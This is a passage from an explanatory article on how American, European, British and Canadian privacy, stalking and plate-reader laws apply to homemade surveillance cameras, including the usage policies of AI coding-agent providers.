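An official camera must meet more requirements. Residents can ask the police for one online, but the director of the police traffic division must approve the site, and Montgomery County must advertise it in a newspaper before enforcement begins. Fairbank was disappointed that, after residents had complained about speeding for years, the county sent someone out and removed the box the same day.

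Another resident, Jake Meer, came home from holiday to find the box just past his front yard. He understood why it was there but wondered whether the builder should have consulted him. American law rarely requires people to consult their neighbours before pointing a camera at the street.

### Filming the street in the United States

Americans may generally film whatever they can see from a public place or their own property. Several federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects filming the police at work in public. The main privacy claim against a neighbour, intrusion upon seclusion, requires an intrusion into private affairs that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Filming a car on a public road rarely meets that test, though aiming a camera at a bedroom window could.

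Recording sound carries more legal risk than recording pictures. Maryland, for instance, generally forbids recording a private conversation unless everyone in it consents. A builder who asks an agent to save video clips may get audio as well, and a microphone on a porch can pick up two people talking on the pavement.

The federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 also limits who may obtain personal details from motor vehicle records, and it lets people sue anyone who obtains or uses theirs for a forbidden purpose. A neighbour who persuades a friend at the agency to look up a plate's owner could therefore owe damages, though not for recognising the car.

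### Laws on plate readers

Most of the recent plate-reader laws regulate the police. Connecticut's covers public agencies and their contractors, and lets agencies keep the data for at most 21 days (Chen, *Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*, 2026). Oregon's has a similar focus (OPB, *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers*, 2026). The ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026), a template for legislators, would restrict use by "any government entity", so, like the other two, it would not apply to a homeowner.

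The Arkansas General Assembly's *Senate Bill 446* (2025) keeps a general ban on plate readers that covers individuals, companies and the state, with some exceptions. Landowners, leaseholders and businesses may use one for "promoting public safety, deterring crime, and monitoring access" to their own property. They must delete the data within 60 days, may not sell or trade it commercially, and must count the plates scanned and the confirmed matches every six months in case legislators ask.

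A plate reader on a car's dashboard, like Sistilli's, seems to fit none of the exceptions. A porch camera that logs everyone driving past is a harder case. If a court reads the three purposes as a single test, the owner would have to show that the log helps monitor access to the property, which is difficult when most of the cars never turn in.

The same law gave the state's attorney general power to enforce the ban. Before that, enforcement depended on lawsuits by injured people, who can still sue over harm to their business, person or reputation, as The National Law Review notes. Digital Recognition Network, a company that collects plate sightings on a huge scale, had challenged an earlier version of the ban as a restriction on free speech. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2015 because the officials it had sued had no power to enforce the ban. The next challenger will be able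 to sue the attorney general, and Arkansas may have to defend the ban on its merits.

Indiana's governor signed a narrower law in February 2026 that prohibits homeowners' associations from installing plate cameras, according to The Indiana Citizen. The ban should be fairly easy to enforce, because an association has a board, a budget and members who read the minutes. But it doesn't obviously stop a member from putting a plate reader on their own garage.

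### California's $2,500 minimum

California's law applies to any "person" who runs a plate-reader system. McGuireWoods' *California’s Automated License Plate Recognition Law Draws Increased Litigation Exposure* (2026) warns businesses that a single, easily avoidable camera is enough for the law to apply. The operator must publish a policy covering, among other things, why it collects plates, how it shares and protects the data, how it corrects errors and how long it keeps the records. Someone harmed by a violation can sue a person who knowingly caused the harm, and a court may award at least $2,500.

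In 2026, two courts appeared to disagree about what counts as harm. In *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts*, a driver sued a car park that had not published a policy. The court let the case go ahead because the missing policy violated the driver's right to know how the car park used his data. In *Mata v. Digital Recognition Network*, the company had a policy, which the plaintiff called "lip service". He lost because nobody had breached or misused his data, according to McGuireWoods' *California Court Rules Automated License Plate Recognition Law Requires Actual Harm* (2026). The company's system held more than nine billion plate records, according to Manatt's *Reading the Fine Print* (2026).

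A hobbyist who logs plates in a spreadsheet without knowing about the statute could therefore be in a worse legal position than a company with nine billion records and a privacy policy. On paper, the hobbyist's liability for a log of 2,000 different drivers, at $2,500 each, would be $5 million.

Hardly anyone would bring that case, because a lawyer who won $5 million against a retired homeowner would collect very little of it. *Bartholomew* led to a wave of class actions against shopping malls, hotels and medical centres, which have money and thousands of customers. The statute's damages are therefore a real threat to a landlord with forty flats, but a homeowner faces almost no risk unless a particular driver is angry enough to sue over a single claim.

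Compliance would also be easy. An AI agent could write the policy in a minute, and the law doesn't limit the purposes for collecting data or how long an operator may keep it. Drivers gain little beyond notice when an owner publishes a ten-year storage period.

### Faces

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, the strictest American law on face recognition, covers any "private entity", which it defines to include individuals. Before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, the operator must inform that person in writing and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

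A porch camera that recognises faces is very hard to run lawfully in Illinois because a homeowner cannot get a release from everyone who walks past. Because of the law, Amazon's Ring did not offer face recognition in Illinois when it introduced the feature for its doorbells in late 2025.

The Act doesn't cover searches by clothing. A program that looks for "man in a red jacket, limping" doesn't measure faces, but on a short street it might pick out one resident nearly as well as a program that does.

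### Stalking law and the search nobody sees

Stalking and harassment laws apply to everyone. They typically require a course of conduct, meaning at least two acts, that is directed at a particular person and would make a reasonable person afraid or seriously distressed. A man who points a camera at his ex-wife's new flat and texts her about her visitors has probably met that test.

The test works badly for a camera that records everybody. Suppose a man logs every car on his street for a year, then starts searching the log for one woman's plate each night. The logging wasn't directed at her, and she can't notice the searches. Flock keeps a record of police searches, and some departments have used such records to discipline officers. A homemade system keeps a search history only if the builder asks for one, and he has a reason not to if it would incriminate him.

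A protective order is probably the quickest remedy once a victim knows about the monitoring. A judge can issue one within days, often without the victim needing a lawyer, and the police can arrest someone who violates it. The order can also require the owner to stop recording, which a fine would not do.

### The Flock ruling and the neighbour

In October 2026, Judge Hill threw out evidence from a warrantless Flock search in the case of Melisa Kyle, after a Tulsa County deputy had found a large quantity of methamphetamine in the car she was driving. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence decision*, traces Hill's reasoning to *Chatrie v. United States*. The Supreme Court held in that case, decided in June, that the Fourth Amendment limits police searches of the phone location histories that technology companies keep. Hill observed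 that phones also move through public places in plain view, so being on a public road could not be enough to remove the protection.

In her best-known passage, Hill wrote that friends might mention seeing you drive past the store, but we don't expect them to say, "Hey, I have been following your car for the last 30 days". Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) quotes the passage at length. Hill used the comparison to show how strange the deputy's conduct was. But a friend who followed your car for 30 days with a garage camera would not violate the Fourth Amendment, because it restrains only the government.

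The remedy would not work against a neighbour either. Hill excluded the evidence from Kyle's prosecution, which takes away what the police gained from the search, but a neighbour prosecutes nobody, so there is nothing to exclude. Even in police cases, the ruling's reach is uncertain. It doesn't bind other courts, a federal judge in California had reached the opposite conclusion the month before, and Flock expects a higher court to overturn it, according to Constantin (2026), in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*.

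If other judges follow Hill, private logs could become more attractive to the police. An officer who needs a warrant for a month of Flock sightings might find it easier to ask residents what their own cameras recorded. Arkansas law partly addresses this by requiring a valid subpoena before the government can force private operators to hand over plate data, but that requirement doesn't cover owners who share it voluntarily.

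### A broken window in the Czech Republic

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers anyone who handles information about identifiable people, including individuals, but exempts "purely personal or household" activity. A home camera that records identifiable people is therefore covered unless its use fits that exemption.

František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under the eaves of his house in 2007 after attacks on him and his family. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. When somebody broke a window with a catapult, he gave the recording to the police, who identified two suspects. One of them questioned whether the camera was legal, and the Czech data protection office found that Ryneš had broken the law by filming people on the footpath without their consent and without telling them.

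The EU Court of Justice ruled on the case in December 2014, under the directive that preceded the GDPR. It held that the household exemption does not apply to a camera that covers even part of a public space, because the camera points outward from the user's private setting. The GDPR uses the same wording for the exemption.

This doesn't ban home cameras. The court added that protecting one's property, health and life can be a legitimate reason to film. But an owner whose camera covers the street must have such a reason, tell people about the camera, film no more than necessary, delete recordings when they are no longer needed and answer requests from the people in them. European regulators advise that keeping footage for longer than about 72 hours, a twentieth of Arkansas's 60 days, needs stronger justification.

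A coding agent makes the European rule matter more because it can help a camera owner build a searchable, year-long log of every neighbour's plate. After a burglary, an owner can fairly easily justify a camera that records over itself every three days, but such a log is harder to justify, and the owner cannot rely on the household exemption.

### Who enforces the European rule

Regulators can't inspect millions of homes, so they depend on complaints. Spain's data protection authority is unusually willing to act on them, and has fined many householders, often a few hundred euros, over cameras that film the street or a neighbour's door. Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, but its regulator relies more on advice and letters, and usually leaves neighbours to sue each other.

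Data protection and harassment law can apply to a private person's cameras in England. In 2021 a county court judge in Oxford ruled for Mary Fairhurst, finding that her neighbour Jon Woodard had breached data protection law and that his conduct amounted to harassment. Woodard had installed several cameras, including a Ring doorbell. The judge especially criticised their microphones, which could pick up conversations well outside his property.

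Businesses face larger penalties. In September 2025 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined the Paris department store La Samaritaine €100,000 for storeroom cameras that were disguised as smoke detectors and also recorded sound. Employees had found the cameras and taken them down in 2023, within weeks of their installation.

In each of these cases, somebody noticed a device. European law gives that person substantial legal options, but it doesn't help anyone discover that the ordinary-looking doorbell across the road also reads number plates.

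### What law governed Sistilli's camera

Canada's federal privacy statute, PIPEDA, covers organisations that handle personal information in the course of commercial activity. It exempts individuals who collect information only for personal or domestic purposes, and anyone who collects it only for journalistic, artistic or literary purposes. Ontario, where Sistilli lives, has no general privacy statute of its own for private parties.

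Sistilli could probably rely on one of the exemptions. If his YouTube channel earns money, his project looks more like a commercial activity than a hobby, but a video that examines police surveillance by imitating it is arguably journalism. His camera also looked only for police cars, and a patrol car's plate identifies a vehicle that several officers may share. TechSpot reports that the officers worried about their safety but mentions no law he might have broken.

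The offence closest to those worries is criminal harassment, which includes repeatedly watching somebody's home or workplace in a way that makes the person reasonably fear for their safety. Two blurred pictures in an hour fall far short of that, but a published map of the driveways where patrol cars are parked overnight might come close.

Drivers in Ontario can sue for intrusion upon seclusion, which the province's Court of Appeal recognised in *Jones v. Tsige* (2012). Winnie Tsige, a bank employee, had looked at the account records of her partner's ex-wife at least 174 times in four years, and the court awarded the ex-wife $10,000. Someone who repeatedly searched a homemade log for one plate would be doing much the same thing. But the court was thinking of matters such as finances and health, and a judge might not treat trips on public roads as equally private.

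### Providers of coding agents

Many builders use AI from Anthropic or OpenAI to make their software, so those companies' usage policies apply to them. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in September 2025 forbids customers from tracking a person's physical location without consent, and gives facial recognition as an example. The October 2025 revision of OpenAI's policies forbids monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation, and building face recognition databases without consent.

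Read literally, Anthropic's rule covers a landlord who records which nights a tenant's boyfriend parks outside. The company would have trouble spotting him, because he might ask for "a program that logs plates in my car park and counts overnight stays", and a legitimate car park operator could make the same request. The agent can see the code, but not where the camera points or who has agreed to be monitored.

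OpenAI has banned people for building monitoring tools. In February 2025 it reported removing accounts that had used ChatGPT to edit and debug code for a system meant to find posts about protests in Western countries and report them to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 it described another user who wanted help planning a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, with police records. Both users had described their aims in writing, but someone with a grudge against a neighbour could ask for help with a monitoring tool without mentioning the grudge.

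The February case also shows the limits of a ban. The protest-monitoring tool itself appeared to run on Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, so closing an account would not stop someone who already has a copy from using it.

Downloadable models are usually somewhat behind the best closed ones, but the gap is little obstacle to building a surveillance tool. Traffi's builder made a working traffic monitor in January 2025 with models that the best downloadable ones have long since surpassed. A would-be stalker doesn't need the strongest model to write a plate reader, and may find one already made online.

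Providers have more influence over people who mean no harm. Most will accept whatever design the agent proposes. If the agent's designs deleted unmatched plates after a week, discarded sound and logged each search unless the user asked otherwise, thousands of systems would change. A user could remove these features with one sentence, but a neighbourhood group that never thought about storage would get a sensible limit. No statute could do this as easily, though a legislature could require providers to do it.

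### Licensing

A licence would let a state check a system before anyone relies on it, as type approval does for official cameras. Suppose a state has three million households and one in a hundred runs a homemade reader. An inspector who makes four visits a day, 230 days a year, would see 920 homes, so visiting all 30,000 once a year would take about 33 inspectors. They would first have to find the readers, and American inspectors normally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in.

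In 2018 Sweden stopped requiring most private operators to get permits for cameras in public places and relied on the GDPR instead. Licensing makes more sense for people who already deal with the state. A towing company usually needs a licence to operate, and the office that grants it could require a tested detector and a photograph of the sign for every tow. If the company refused, the office could take away its income by withdrawing the licence, whereas a homeowner who loses a camera licence can keep using the camera.

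### Retention limits

Arkansas's 60-day and Connecticut's 21-day limits on keeping data are easy to follow, because deleting old rows from a database takes one line of code. Such limits reduce the damage from a leak and stop an owner from looking up a visit from last year.

Retention limits protect regular passers-by much less than occasional ones. A commuter who drives past every weekday appears about 43 times in a 60-day log and 15 times in a 21-day log, and even a one-week log would show when the commuter's house is usually empty. The limit would have to be a day or two to hide a routine.

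Nobody outside the house can see whether the owner deletes old records. The attorney general could check after a complaint, and a lawsuit could force the owner to hand over the log. Its oldest entry would show whether it held records past the limit, but the owner might have copied older records elsewhere. A retention limit therefore mostly affects people who are willing to follow it, and otherwise adds a charge against someone already in trouble for something worse.

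### A ban on publishing plates

A rule against publishing these records would be the easiest to enforce because violations are public. Anyone could report a web page that lists private cars by time and place, and its host could remove it without knowing who built the camera. The rule would also stop the harm that spreads furthest, in which a wrong speed reading becomes a public accusation.

In Europe the GDPR already covers most monitoring by private individuals. The Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that a Swedish church volunteer, Bodil Lindqvist, could not claim the household exemption for a web page about her colleagues, because an indefinite number of people could read it.

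In the United States a ban would face a serious First Amendment challenge. The Supreme Court has repeatedly protected people who publish truthful information that they obtained lawfully, including a newspaper that printed a rape victim's name in *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989). A narrower ban would be more likely to survive. It could cover logs that show a private person's movements over several days, but exempt a single clip of a dangerous driver or a map of government vehicles like SparrowMap's. A ban on selling such logs would be even more likely to survive, but it would not cover a neighbour who gives them away.

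A ban on publishing does not cover a list that its owner keeps private. A landlord could use such a list to decide against renewing a lease without publishing anything.

### A right to see one's own record

Drivers could enforce a right of access, so it is the only one of the four rules whose enforcement would grow with the number of cameras. Europeans already have this right. The owner of a camera that films the street must normally give people who ask a free copy of their own data within a month.

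American courts are still deciding whether the police must give drivers the images they hold of their cars. William Freeman asked the police in Boulder, Colorado, for the Flock images of his own car, and they refused. On 18 November, Boulder County District Court's *Order Denying Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) let his claim go ahead, along with a broader challenge to the city's cameras at 31 intersections. The judge had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' account was true, so neither side has won yet. Flock stores the images for 30 days, so unless someone preserves them, they could be deleted long before a driver wins a lawsuit to get them.

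Freeman relies on public records law, which doesn't apply to a neighbour. A legislature would have to create a separate right to request records. California has gone part of the way by requiring operators to describe how they correct errors. Drivers would have to prove that the plate is theirs, because otherwise a jealous ex could request a record of someone else's movements. But giving that proof to a suspicious neighbour would reveal whose car it is. A small claims court could check the registration document and pass on only the plate, though this would take up clerks' time.

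The larger problem is that drivers can't ask about a camera they don't know exists. If owners had to post a sign with a contact address, drivers would know whom to ask wherever an owner complied. Owners who didn't comply would be easier to penalise, because anyone who found an unmarked reader could report it without proving what its owner had done with the data. Fixed damages of perhaps $500 for a missing sign or an ignored request would be enough to justify a small claims case but too little to attract a class action against a homeowner. People would still have to spot the camera, which is hard because a plate reader looks like a doorbell camera from the pavement.
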